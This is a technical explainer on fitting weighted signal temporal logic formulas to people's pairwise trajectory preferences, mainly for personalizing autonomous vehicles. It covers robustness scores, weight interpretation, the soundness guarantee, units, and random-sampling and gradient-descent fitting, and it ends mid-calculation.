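# Fitting weighted signal temporal logic formulas to pairwise trajectory preferences

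## Trajectories, temporal logic scores and pairwise comparisons

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on how something behaves over time. Engineers use it to specify what a robot or a car must do, such as keep at least two metres from a pedestrian throughout or reach a charging point within ten minutes. A short calculation takes a formula and a record of how the machine moved and gives a number called the robustness. It is positive if the movement satisfies the formula and negative if the movement violates it, and its size shows by how much. Weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL) multiplies parts of that calculation by positive weights. An engineer can choose the weights by hand, or fit them to a person's answers about which of two drives they prefer, so that the preferred drive in each pair gets the higher weighted robustness. Most of the work on this fitting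 problem concerns self-driving cars. Researchers hope that a car can adapt to its passenger's taste while the traffic rules in the formula keep priority.

### Trajectories and formulas

A trajectory, which the papers also call a signal, is a sequence of measured values over discrete time steps, such as a car's position and speed ten times a second. The smallest piece of a formula is a predicate, which is one inequality on the trajectory at one time, such as speed ≤ 10. The constant, here 10, is the threshold. To compute with a predicate, one rewrites it with zero on the right, so that speed ≤ 10 becomes 10 − speed ≥ 0. The left side is the margin, which is 1 for a car doing 9 and −3 for a car doing 13.

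Larger formulas combine predicates using "not", "and", "or" and three temporal operators, each of which can have a time window. "Always" requires its operand to hold at every step in the window, and "eventually" requires it to hold at one or more steps. "φ₁ until φ₂" requires φ₂ to hold at some step in the window and φ₁ to hold up to that step. For example, a car must wait behind a crossing until the pedestrian has left it. Operators can also be nested, so "eventually always" can require a car to come to rest at a stop sign and stay there.

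STL was developed from linear temporal logic, an older language for sequences of discrete events. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), STL adds support for continuous quantities and explicit numerical time limits.

### Robustness

A formula by itself gives only a yes or a no. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, explained why that is too little for physical systems. If the requirement is x ≤ c, a value slightly above c and a value far above c both count as violations, although a tiny correction would fix only the first. Their robustness score measures how far the signal is from violating or satisfying the requirement. For a single predicate, it is the signed margin between the value and the threshold. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or"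 takes the larger. "Always" works like a long "and", so it takes the smallest score over the time steps in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest. For "φ₁ until φ₂", each candidate step gets the smaller of φ₂'s score there and φ₁'s lowest score up to then, and the formula's score is the largest of these values.

Take a car that passes a pedestrian under the formula

φ = always(distance ≥ 2 m) and always(speed ≤ 10 m/s).

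Each "always" picks out the worst moment of the drive, so only the minimum distance and the top speed matter. Here are three drives:

| Trajectory | Minimum distance | Top speed | Distance margin | Speed margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 m | 9 m/s | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 m | 6 m/s | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 m | 5 m/s | −1 | 5 | −1 |

A is fast and stays far from the pedestrian, B is slow and passes closer, and C breaks the distance rule. A and B both score 1, but this tie depends on the choice of units, because the minimum compares metres directly with metres per second. The score does have a physical meaning, since Donzé and Maler's theorem implies that A would still satisfy φ if all its margins shifted by less than 1 at every moment, for instance through sensor noise.

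Nested minima and maxima also discard much of the information in a trajectory. A drive whose distance to the pedestrian drops to 3 m for a tenth of a second has the same distance score as one that stays at 3 m the whole time. If B slowed from 6 m/s to 2 m/s, its robustness would still be 1, because the distance margin determines the score.

### Adding weights

The weighted score follows the same recursion, except that each operand, or each time step, gets a positive multiplier before the minimum or maximum:

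| Formula | Robustness | Weighted robustness |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ and φ₂ | min(r₁, r₂) | min(w₁·r₁, w₂·r₂) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | max(r₁, r₂) | max(w₁·r₁, w₂·r₂) |
| always φ | minimum over t of r(t) | minimum over t of w(t)·r(t) |
| eventually φ | maximum over t of r(t) | maximum over t of w(t)·r(t) |

Predicates and "not" have no weights. "Until" has two per time step, one for each operand. Setting all weights to 1 gives the ordinary robustness. The number of weights grows quickly. If the drive past the pedestrian lasts 50 steps, φ has 50 weights in each of its two "always" operators and two in the "and", for a total of 102.

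In the running example, we can leave the time weights at 1 and vary only the two weights of the "and", w₁ on distance and w₂ on speed. A then scores min(2w₁, w₂) and B scores min(w₁, 4w₂). With weights (1, 2), A scores 2 and B scores 1, so A wins. With (1, 0.5), A scores 0.5 and B scores 1, so B wins. In general, A beats B exactly when w₂ is larger than w₁. This may look backwards, since a larger weight on speed favours the faster car. The next section explains how to read the weights.

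Weights on time steps can change which step determines the score. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with two quantities measured over four steps, where x is 1, −1, −2, −2 and y is 1, 1, 1, 2. The formula is "eventually (x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0)". Without weights, the "and" yields −1, 1, 1 and 2 at the four steps, and "eventually" takes the maximum, 2, from the last step. With weights 1 and 2 on its operands, the "and" yields −1, 1, 2 and 2. Weights of 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2 on the four steps change these values to −1.5, 0.3, 6 and 2.4, so the score is 6, from the third step.

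Because minima and maxima only select values, the final score is always one predicate's margin at one time, multiplied by the weights between that predicate and the top of the formula. That predicate at that time is the deciding term. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, call the route from it to the top the critical path. With weights (1, 0.5), the deciding term of A is its speed at its fastest moment, and the deciding term of B is its distance at its closest moment.

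### The fitting task

A preference pair consists of two trajectories and a person's answer to which is better. Write s⁺ for the preferred trajectory and s⁻ for the other. A template is a weighted formula whose weights are still unknown (the papers say parametric weighted STL, or PWSTL), and a weight valuation is one assignment of numbers to all of them. Karagulle and colleagues pose the task like this: given a template and a set of preference pairs, find positive weights such that

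weighted robustness of s⁺ > weighted robustness of s⁻, for every pair.

In the running example, the answer "A is better than B" gives the condition w₂ > w₁. Suppose the person also prefers a drive with margins 1.5 and 5 to a drive with margins 3 and 1. That holds exactly when w₂ < 1.5·w₁, so the two answers together put the ratio w₂/w₁ between 1 and 1.5. Only the ratio matters, because doubling both weights doubles every score without changing the order.

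People's answers are often inconsistent or impossible for the formula to express, in which case no valuation matches all of them. The goal is then to match as many as possible. A fitted formula's agreement is the share of pairs it orders as the person did. Finding the best valuation is hard in general because of the nested minima and maxima. Researchers have tried random sampling, gradient descent and mixed-integer programming.

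The method asks for comparisons because few passengers could say what a weight of 0.3 on the fourth time step means to them. Demonstrations of how passengers drive are also a poor guide, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024) argue in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, because surveys suggest that people usually want to be driven differently from the way they drive. The method assumes that everyone accepts the same traffic rules and that each person has, perhaps without knowing it, their own weight valuation, which makes the weighted robustness that person's utility function. This is a strong assumption. For example, φ cannot represent well the taste of a passenger who cares about the total time spent near the pedestrian, because only one moment of each drive enters its score.

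### Soundness and the priority of the rules

A score is sound if its sign always agrees with whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, positive for satisfaction and negative for violation. Ordinary robustness is sound, and Karagulle and colleagues prove that the weighted version is too. The two scores are identical for predicates. Higher in the formula, multiplying by positive weights doesn't change any sign. The minimum of several numbers is positive exactly when all of them are, and the maximum exactly when at least one is, so each operator gives a result with the same sign with or without weights.

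The weights have to be strictly positive for this. C scores min(−w₁, 5w₂), which equals −w₁ for any positive weights. If w₁ were 0, C would score 0 and the score would no longer show the violation. If w₁ were −1 and w₂ were 1, C would score 1, like a drive that keeps the rules.

No fitted formula can therefore rank a rule-breaking trajectory above a rule-abiding one. Suppose someone prefers C to A, perhaps because C is the slowest drive. The fit would need −w₁ > min(2w₁, w₂), which is impossible because the left side is negative and the right side is positive. The pair stays in the wrong order and lowers the agreement, and fitting can only improve the order of the other pairs. Of the six possible rankings of A, B and C, the weights can produce only two: A, B, C and B, A, C.

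This is deliberate. The standard example is the rolling stop, where a driver slows at a stop sign without halting, which some people prefer even though it is illegal. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) adds that preference-learning methods generally assume that users prefer safe options, which is dangerous when users cannot judge safety. With weighted STL, the guarantee holds before users have answered any preference questions, whereas methods without a formula have to learn from examples that violations are bad. A later section reports how those methods performed in tests.

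The guarantee has limits that follow directly from the definitions, and one concerns scores of exactly zero. A car that keeps its distance and has a top speed of exactly 10 m/s satisfies φ but scores 0. Donzé and Maler count a zero as satisfaction, while Karagulle and colleagues conclude nothing from it. Weights cannot change a score of zero, so all trajectories with that score tie, as Karagulle and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper. If the formula contains "not", a violating trajectory can also score zero. The exact guarantee is therefore that a violating trajectory never scores higher than a satisfying one, though the two can tie at zero.

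The weights also affect how drives that break a rule rank against each other. A drive that keeps 5 m away but reaches 13 m/s has margins 3 and −3 and scores −3w₂. It ranks below C if 3w₂ > w₁ and above C if 3w₂ < w₁. So if a controller finds no lawful option, the weights fitted to the passenger's preferences help determine which rule it breaks, even if every comparison in the data was between two lawful drives.

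The guarantee also covers only the rules in the formula, so calling the method safe assumes that someone wrote the right ones. For example, φ has no rule about braking, so a car can score well above zero even if it stops hard enough to throw its passengers against their seat belts.

### Where the idea came from

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020) introduced weighted STL in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* to express that some requirements or moments matter more than others. In one of their examples, a car on a two-lane road has to reach a goal but must either drive through a blocked area or leave its lane. With a larger weight on avoiding the blocked area, the route that leaves the lane gets the higher score, though both scores are negative. They chose all weights by hand and left learning them to future work.

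In an "and", the later formulas divide each weight by the sum of the weights, then multiply a satisfied part's score by one minus the result and a violated part's score by the result, rather than multiplying by the original weight. Under this rule, weights (1, 2) give A a score of about 0.33 and B about 0.67, so B wins, whereas A won above. Weights from the 2020 paper therefore cannot be used directly in the later formulas.

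Yan and Julius (2021), in *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, learned the weights with a neural network that has one neuron per subformula. The network classified labelled time series (in their test, by whether an office was occupied) and used no preference data. Karagulle and colleagues at the University of Michigan and the Toyota Research Institute then fitted the weights to pairwise comparisons, in a conference poster in 2023 and a full paper in 2024. The literature since then is small. The group's project page, *Safe Preference Learning*, lists four papers from 2024 to 2026, and Karagulle and Ozay co-wrote all four.

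## Writing the formula and reading its weights

Before anyone compares two drives, an engineer has to decide which requirements go into the formula, which weights to fit from the comparisons, and what units to use for each margin. These decisions limit which preferences the formula can express and affect what the fitted weights mean.

### Requirements and free weights

For a junction with a stop sign, Karagulle and colleagues wrote this formula in 2024:

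eventually always (x − x_stop ≥ 0 and v = 0), and always (v ≥ 0).

Here x is the car's position, x_stop is the position of the sign and v is the speed. The car must eventually stop and stay stopped, and it must never reverse. Even a formula this short is easy to get wrong. The car is supposed to stop before the sign, but if x increases in the direction of travel, the first inequality requires it to stop at the sign or past it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) concludes from tests with people that temporal logic specifications are not inherently readable, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how readable they are. Karagulle and colleagues write that the main limitation of their 2025 method is the expertise needed to write formulas, and suggest that large language models could translate requirements from plain language.

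The engineer can fix some weights as constants and learn the others from the data. Karagulle and colleagues usually leave all of them free in their experiments. How much freedom this gives depends on how the formula is written. The score depends only on the product of the weights on the path from each predicate to the top of the formula, which Karagulle and colleagues call the base weight. The running example φ, with 50 time steps, has 102 weights but only 100 base weights, which can take any positive values. The formula "always (distance ≥ 2 and speed ≤ 10)" accepts exactly the same drives but has 52 weights, and the ratio between its speed and distance base weights has to be the same at every step. Karagulle and colleagues give a two-step example that such a formula cannot produce, with base weights of 10 and 10 at the first step and 10 and 12.5 at the second. So the shorter formula could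 not represent the preferences of a passenger who minds speed most at the start of the drive and closeness most at the end.

### Units

The tie between A and B depended on the choice of units. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this kind of difficulty the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. Their paper is about falsification, the search for inputs that make a system break its specification. One of their requirements is that a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin can be in the thousands while the speed margin is in the tens, so one can hide the other completely. Counting revolutions per hour would turn 4,000 into 240,000 and make this worse.

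A score can also mislead a reader who doesn't know which quantity it came from. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the requirement that speed stays below 50 for ten seconds or engine speed rises above 2,700 within thirty. If a car's speed peaks at 5 and its engine speed at 1,000, the margins are 45 and −1,700, and the "or" takes the larger, 45. That is almost the best possible value, since the speed margin can only range from −70 to 50, but it looks close to a violation beside engine margins, which can reach 2,100. To address this, the paper tracks the range of the predicate that supplied the score.

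In practice, the choice of units affects the fit, even though free weights can in principle compensate for it. If an engineer measures speed in km/h instead of m/s, every speed margin in φ grows by a factor of 3.6, and dividing the speed weight by 3.6 restores all the scores. But suppose a program draws both weights of the "and" uniformly between 0 and 1, with the time weights left at 1. With speed in m/s, A beats B when w₂ > w₁, which happens in half of the draws. With speed in km/h, A beats B when 3.6·w₂ > w₁, which happens in about 86% of them. The change of units therefore biases the search strongly towards the faster car before any answers are used.

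Rescaling the data is one way to reduce such biases. In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of Formula 1 races at Monza, using signals such as grid position, lap time and time in the pit lane. For each year, they used the smallest and largest values to rescale every signal and threshold to the range from 0 to 1. A margin is then a fraction of that year's range, which makes the quantities comparable. However, a single very slow lap can widen the range and shrink the differences between all the other laps. One second can also count for more in one year than in another, even with the same weights.

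### The direction in which a weight acts

With the distance weight and the time weights fixed at 1, raising the speed weight changes the scores of A and B as follows. The deciding quantity is in brackets.

| w₂ | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 (speed) | 0.8 (speed) | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (speed) | 1 (distance) | B |
| 1.5 | 1.5 (speed) | 1 (distance) | A |
| 3 | 2 (distance) | 1 (distance) | A |

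Each car's score is its smallest weighted margin. When the speed weight is small, the weighted speed margin is the smallest for both cars, so speed determines both scores and the slower car scores higher. When the speed weight is large, the distance margin is the smallest, so distance determines the scores. A large speed weight therefore describes a passenger who cares about distance.

A drive scores at least c if its distance margin is at least c/w₁ and its speed margin is at least c/w₂. The larger a requirement's weight, the smaller the margin needed. With weights (1, 0.5), a distance margin of 1 m counts as much as a speed margin of 2 m/s.

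The direction reverses when a drive violates both requirements. Two margins of −1 give min(−w₁, −w₂), and now the larger weight decides. It also reverses for "or", which takes the maximum. If the two margins are equal, the weight that decides is:

| Operator | Both margins positive | Both margins negative |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | smaller | larger |
| "or", "eventually" | larger | smaller |

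This is a problem when a controller has no lawful option and the fitted weights help determine which rule it breaks. For the passenger with weights (1, 3), driving 1 m too close scores −1 and driving 1 m/s too fast scores −3. A controller that maximizes the score will therefore drive too close, even though this passenger's ranking of A and B depends only on distance.

### A definition in which larger means more important

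To avoid the reversal, Mehdipour and colleagues divide each weight by the sum of the weights, and for the satisfied parts of an "and" they use one minus this normalized weight.

In their example, a signal S must stay at or above 1 from time 1 to 6, with weight 4, and at or below 3 from time 2 to 5, with weight 2. The normalized weights are 2/3 and 1/3. For a signal that satisfies both parts with a margin of 0.25, the score is

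min(1/3 × 0.25, 2/3 × 0.25) = 0.083,

and for a signal that violates both by 0.25 it is

min(2/3 × (−0.25), 1/3 × (−0.25)) = −0.166.

The part with weight 4 determines the score in both cases. Multiplying by the original weights, as Karagulle and colleagues do, would give min(1, 0.5) = 0.5 and min(−1, −0.5) = −1, so the part with weight 2 would determine the first score and the part with weight 4 the second.

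Mehdipour and colleagues reverse the rule for "or", multiplying a satisfied part by its normalized weight and a violated part by one minus that weight. In their example, the alternatives have weights 10 and 1, so a signal that satisfies only the first by 0.5 scores 0.45, and one that satisfies only the second by 0.5 scores 0.045. If a signal violates both by the same amount, the first alternative still determines the score. When margins are equal, the part with the larger weight determines the score in all four cells of the table above.

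For an "and" with two satisfied parts, the two definitions differ only in that the weights are swapped. One minus the first normalized weight is the second normalized weight, so weights (4, 2) in one definition rank the signals as (2, 4) does in the other. With more parts, Mehdipour and colleagues' definition is more restrictive. For example, it can't express an "always" in which two steps each get a tenth of the multiplier that the other steps get, so that those two usually decide the score. Every multiplier on a satisfied step is below 1, so these two would have to add up to less than 0.2, but they add up to two minus two normalized weights, which is more than 1. The direct multiplication used in the fitting papers has no such limit. It also gives the ordinary robustness when all weights are 1, whereas two equal weights halve every score in the other definition.

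Yan and Julius object that a part with no weight can still decide Mehdipour and colleagues' score. With margins 1, 3 and 3 and normalized weights 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the terms are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, so the first part sets the minimum despite its zero weight. They replace the minimum with a weighted average in which an exponential factor gives the lowest margins extra influence, and a parameter σ sets how sharply it favours them. A part with zero weight then has no influence, and of two parts with equal margins, the one with the larger weight has more. But the average is not sound, because it can be positive when a drive breaks a rule. Drive C, which breaks the distance rule, has margins of −1 for distance and 5 for speed. With σ = 1 and a speed weight 100 times the distance weight, its score is about 0.19.

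The same list of weights can mean opposite things under different definitions. Yan and Julius give the example of an "always" over five steps with weights of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0005, 0.5 and 0.4984, and conclude that the last two steps matter and the first three can be dropped. With the same weights, under Karagulle and colleagues' definition, a signal that satisfies the requirement by the same margin at every step would get its score from the first step.

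### Reading fitted weights

In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues described each learned weight as directly interpretable because its value quantifies the relative importance of its subformula or time step. In their 2024 paper on choosing questions, they had warned that the magnitudes of the weights are not easy to interpret, although the order of the weighted robustness values can be interpreted. As an example, they compared "φ₁ and φ₂" with "not (φ₃ and φ₄)". If a trajectory satisfies both φ₁ and φ₂ and violates both φ₃ and φ₄, and the two parts of each formula have equal scores, the smaller weight determines the result in the first formula and the larger weight determines it in the second.

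The warning is the better guide, both because of the changes of direction and because different weights can produce the same scores. In φ, setting the speed weight in the "and" to 2 and all the speed time weights to 1 gives the same scores as setting the speed weight to 1 and all those time weights to 2. Someone who looks only at the "and" would see speed weighted twice as heavily as distance in the first case and equally in the second.

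In their Formula 1 results, Karagulle and colleagues rank starting position as the most important part of the learned formula when retired cars and non-starters are left out, followed by lap times, pit times, the gap to the car in front and completed laps. When those cars are included, lap times come first and completed laps second. They don't report the weights for either ranking. The formula joins its five parts with "and", so if the rankings simply run from the largest weight to the smallest, they may be close to the reverse of the order in which the parts determine the scores of cars that satisfy the formula.

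One can read the weights more reliably by multiplying them along each path, applying the products to real trajectories and counting how often each predicate determines the result. This also accounts for the units, since the calculation includes the margins.

### Only ratios matter

In any formula, multiplying all the weights of the outermost weighted operator by the same positive number does not change any ranking. Karagulle and colleagues use this to prove that if some positive valuation orders all the pairs correctly, then so does one in the unit box, where every weight is greater than 0 and at most 1. The search therefore never has to try weights above 1.

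The proof is a procedure that starts at the bottom of the formula. At each operator, divide its weights by the largest of them and multiply the weights one level up by that number, so that the score stays the same. At the top, just divide by the largest weight. For the four-step example from the previous section, "eventually (x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0)", this gives:

| Stage | Weights of "eventually" | Weights of "and" | Score |
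|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1.5, 0.3, 3, 1.2 | 1, 2 | 6 |
| After dividing the "and" weights by 2 | 3, 0.6, 6, 2.4 | 0.5, 1 | 6 |
| After dividing the "eventually" weights by 6 | 0.5, 0.1, 1, 0.4 | 0.5, 1 | 1 |

The last stage divides every other trajectory's score by 6 too, so the ranking stays the same.

Multiplying every weight in a formula by the same number can change how the formula ranks trajectories. In "always (distance ≥ 2) and always (speed ≤ 10 and braking ≤ 3)", the path from distance to the top of the formula has two weights, and the path from speed has three. Doubling all the weights therefore multiplies the distance terms by 4 but the speed terms by 8. Karagulle and colleagues (2026) explain that rescaling preserves the ranking if the product of the scaling factors is the same along every path.

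The theorem also requires the lower limit of the box to be zero. In the 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues allow a positive lower limit and cite the same theorem, but its proof does not cover that case. For example, if only the two weights of the "and" in φ are free and both must lie between 0.1 and 1, their ratio cannot exceed 10, so answers that require w₂ to be twenty times w₁ have no solution in the box, although they have one outside it.

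### Requirements with an equals sign

The stop-sign formula contains v = 0, which is short for "v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0". Its score is the minimum of v and −v, which is zero for a car at rest and negative for a moving car. Because "and" joins this condition to the rest of the formula, no trajectory can score above zero, with or without weights, and all lawful stops that score zero tie.

Karagulle and colleagues replace the equality v = 0 with a Boolean signal b, which is plus infinity when the equality holds and minus infinity otherwise. Positive weights do not change an infinite value, so the "and" depends only on the position margin while the car is at rest and is minus infinity while it is moving. They use the same kind of signal to show whether a pedestrian is present. When no one is crossing, the crossing requirement is plus infinity and does not affect the minimum over time.

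This replacement is not enough for the stop-sign formula as printed. The score of its last part, "always (v ≥ 0)", is the car's lowest speed, which is zero for any car that stops, so the whole formula still cannot score above zero. Karagulle and colleagues' fits did distinguish between lawful stops, so their calculation presumably handled that part differently, perhaps as another Boolean signal.

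The replacement also loses information about violations. A car that creeps past the sign at 0.1 m/s and one that drives past at 15 m/s both score minus infinity, although robustness was originally meant to measure such differences. A tolerance, such as speed ≤ 0.1, would preserve these differences. A stopped car would then have a margin of 0.1, and a large weight could keep that small number from determining every score. But the formula would accept a car that creeps forward at 0.1 m/s.

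In the active-learning experiments, Karagulle and colleagues first checked that every trajectory satisfied the formula. They then set the value of the stopping requirement to infinity, which in effect removed it from the score. The guarantee therefore holds for a new trajectory only if someone repeats the check.

### Comfort clauses

Without the stopping requirement, the traffic rule in Karagulle and colleagues' pedestrian scenario is only "always (d ≥ 2)", where d is the distance to the pedestrian. Under this rule, lawful drives could differ only in their distances. To provide more weights and so capture more preferences, they added "always (acceleration ≤ 10 and jerk ≤ 30)", where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. They describe this comfort rule as trivially true for any vehicle that behaves reasonably. For an overtaking manoeuvre, they likewise added requirements that the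 lateral distance, longitudinal distance and relative speed never fall below zero.

The comfort clauses add new measurements that vary between lawful drives. Extra weights alone are not enough, since repeating a clause inside an "and" adds weights without adding any rankings. The weights then determine whether the new measurements ever set a drive's score. For example, a drive with a minimum distance of 5 m, a peak acceleration of 4 and a peak jerk of 12 has margins of 3, 6 and 18. With equal weights, distance sets the score. Jerk sets it only if its weight is less than a sixth of the distance weight and less than a third of the acceleration weight.

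The Formula 1 formula relies heavily on clauses of this kind. One requires the completed share of the race to be at least zero, which is always true. Another requires a starting position of 20 or better, which is always true in a field of 20 cars but gives the car that starts last a margin of zero. As written, the formula cannot give that car a positive score under any weights, so the car can never rank above one with a positive score.

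Including a comfort clause in the formula also makes exceeding its limit a violation. Suppose one car brakes sharply and stays 4 m from a pedestrian, but its jerk peaks at 35, while another drives smoothly and passes 1.5 m from a pedestrian. The first exceeds the jerk limit of 30 by 5, and the second falls short of the 2 m distance limit by 0.5. With equal weights they score −5 and −0.5, so the near miss ranks above the emergency stop. The order is right only if the jerk weight is less than a tenth of the distance weight. Raising the jerk limit to 300 would let the emergency stop satisfy the jerk clause, but the relative difference in margin between smooth and rough driving would then be small. Peak jerks of 12 and 24 have margins of 18 and 6 under the old limit, and 288 and 276 under the new one.

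## Fitting weights by random sampling and by gradient descent

### The objective

In 2024, Karagulle and colleagues wrote the fitting task as an optimization problem over the unit box:

maximize over w: the number of pairs with r(s⁺) − r(s⁻) > 0,

where r is the weighted robustness under the weights w. A tie counts as a wrong order. If some valuation orders every pair correctly, then every solution of this problem does so too.

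The count is hard to maximize because it is flat almost everywhere. Call the other two drives from the running example E (margins 1.5 and 5) and F (margins 3 and 1). The person prefers A to B and E to F, and the count changes with the ratio of the weights as follows:

| w₂/w₁ | A above B | E above F | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| between 1 and 1.5 | yes | yes | 2 |
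| above 1.5 | yes | no | 1 |

Within each row the count is constant, so its derivative with respect to either weight is zero. At ratios of 1 and 1.5 the count jumps and has no derivative. A program that starts at a ratio of 0.5 and changes it slightly in either direction still gets a count of 1, so it has no basis for choosing a direction.

A 2026 example by Karagulle and colleagues has four trajectories and an "and" with two weights. The ranking changes only when the ratio of the weights passes 1/16, 1/4, 1, 4 or 16, so the formula can produce only six of the 24 possible rankings. (They list seven, but two of those would need a ratio both above and below 1, and they leave out one that does occur.) Whatever a person answers about these four trajectories, the number of answers the formula matches is constant within each of the six ranges of the ratio.

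The problem is also non-convex, so the average of two good valuations can be a bad one. Suppose φ has a third requirement, on braking, with weight w₃, and the preferred drive has margins 2, 2 and 1 while the other drive has margins 1, 1 and 2. With weights (0.2, 1, 0.5), the preferred drive scores 0.4 and the other scores 0.2. The scores are the same with weights (1, 0.2, 0.5). With the average of these weights, (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), the preferred drive scores only 0.5 and the other scores 0.6. Standard methods for convex problems therefore cannot guarantee the best solution, even for a single pair.

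### Random sampling

The simplest method is random sampling, which uses no derivatives. The program draws each weight uniformly between 0 and 1, scores all the trajectories, and counts the pairs in the right order. It repeats this many times and keeps the valuation with the highest count. The theorem in the previous section justifies restricting the search to this range. Karagulle and colleagues used 1,000 draws for each training set of 35 pairs in 2024, and 10,000 draws for the Formula 1 data in 2025.

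In the running example, a draw orders both pairs correctly if the ratio falls between 1 and 1.5, which happens with probability 1/6. The chance that every draw misses this range is about 16% with ten draws and practically zero with 1,000.

Karagulle and colleagues also wanted the two scores in a pair to differ by more than 5% of the range of scores across all the trajectories. In the example, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ between 1 and 1.5, the lowest score is B's, which is 1, and the highest is E's, which is 1.5. The range is 0.5, so the scores in each pair must differ by more than 0.025. This narrows the acceptable ratios from between 1 and 1.5 to between 1.025 and 1.475. Doubling all the weights doubles both the differences and the range, so the rule does not depend on the scale of the weights. However, adding a trajectory with an extreme score widens the range and makes the rule stricter for every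 pair.

Random sampling works without this rule, but Karagulle and colleagues give two reasons for using it. A controller built from the fitted formula should reflect the preferences more reliably if the scores are well separated. The rule should also give gradient descent better starting points, because the smooth loss described below closely matches the count when the scores are far apart.

### How coverage thins

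Suppose a good fit has to meet ten conditions like w₂ > w₁, each on a separate pair of weights. One random draw meets all ten with probability 1/1,024, so 1,000 draws have about a 62% chance of including at least one success. With twenty conditions, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Ten times as many draws offset only three or four more conditions, and φ has 102 weights for a drive of 50 steps.

Regardless of the number of weights, the best of 1,000 random draws has a 95% probability of being among the best 0.3% of the box by volume. However, the very best valuations may fill a much smaller part of the box, as seems to be the case for the Formula 1 data. In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues repeated a search of 10,000 draws 1,000 times on these data, excluding retired cars and non-starters. The mean training agreement was 86.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points, while mixed-integer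 programming found a valuation with 92.9%. Similar results from repeated searches are therefore weak evidence that the search has found the best valuation.

Uniform draws also favour some valuations over others. For example, a drive scored on "always (distance ≥ 2)" over 50 steps might have a margin of 1 at its closest step and 10 at all the others. Without weights, the closest step determines the score. With uniform random weights, it does so in only about 20% of draws. In the other 80%, at least one of the 49 other steps has a weight less than a tenth of the closest step's weight, so the score comes from a moment when the car was far from the pedestrian.

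Two remedies require little extra computation. Including the valuation with all weights equal to 1 among the draws ensures that the training agreement is never lower than with ordinary robustness. Drawing the time weights between 0.5 and 1 would make the closest step determine the result in every draw in this example, but it would also prevent any step from counting more than twice as much as another.

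### Building a loss for gradient descent

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces a loss. It needs a loss with useful derivatives, so Karagulle and colleagues replace the parts of the objective that have jumps or kinks.

They first turn the formula into a computation graph, as in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020). They start from its syntax tree, which has the outermost operator at the top and the predicates at the bottom. Reversing the tree's arrows gives the order of calculation. For φ, the program computes the distance and speed margins at every step, multiplies them by the time weights, takes the minimum for each "always", multiplies the two results by w₁ and w₂, and takes the smaller. Software such as PyTorch records these operations, then goes through them backwards, using the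 chain rule to calculate how the score changes with each weight. Leung and colleagues show that the amount of computation grows at most quadratically with the length of the signal and linearly with the size of the formula.

A minimum has kinks where two of its terms are equal, so the program uses a soft minimum. There are two common versions:

- log-sum-exp: −(1/β)·log Σ exp(−βxᵢ)
- weighted mean: Σ xᵢ·exp(−βxᵢ) / Σ exp(−βxⱼ)

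The soft maximum is the negative of the soft minimum of the negated values. Both approach the exact operation as β grows. Karagulle and colleagues call β the softness coefficient and set it to 10¹⁰, which makes the smoothing negligible because a term just a millionth above the minimum enters with a factor of exp(−10,000).

The loss then replaces the count with a logistic function for each pair and adds a penalty:

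L = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(M·[r(s⁺) − r(s⁻) − ε])) + log(1 + θ·exp(‖w‖² − ‖w₀‖²)).

A pair contributes almost 0 if its scores are clearly in the right order, almost 1 if they are clearly in the wrong order, and 1/2 if their difference is ε. The steepness M determines how abruptly the contribution changes from 1 to 0. The shift ε discourages ties. With M = 100 and the reported ε = 0.01, a tie contributes about 0.73.

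In the penalty, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, w₀ is the starting valuation and θ is 0.01. Without a penalty, the program could reduce the loss by multiplying all the weights by a large number, which increases every difference and leaves the order unchanged. Karagulle and colleagues say the penalty keeps the norm close to its initial value, but as written it only limits growth, since it gets smaller when the weights shrink. The safety guarantee depends on positive weights, and the penalty is the same for a weight of −0.1 as for a weight of 0.1. The program therefore needs some other way to keep the weights positive, such as writing each one as exp(v) and fitting v.

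The optimizer is Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set the step size, so each step usually moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small. Karagulle and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and random batches of five pairs, and stopped when the loss changed by less than 10⁻⁶. They started from ten random valuations and from the valuation with all weights equal to 1, and reported the best of the eleven results.

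Restarts help when the loss has separate valleys. Suppose two pairs need a ratio above 2 and a third needs one below 0.5. A run that starts at a ratio of 0.3 has only the third pair right, and it would have to pass through ratios where no pair is right to reach the region where two are. A random start has a 1/4 chance of a ratio above 2, so ten random starts all miss that region about 6% of the time. The eleventh start has a ratio of 1, where no pair is right.

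### One gradient by hand

Take the pair "A preferred to B" at weights (1, 0.5), with the time weights at 1. As before, A scores 0.5 from its speed and B scores 1 from its distance. Near these weights the difference is

d = r(A) − r(B) = w₂ − w₁ = −0.5,

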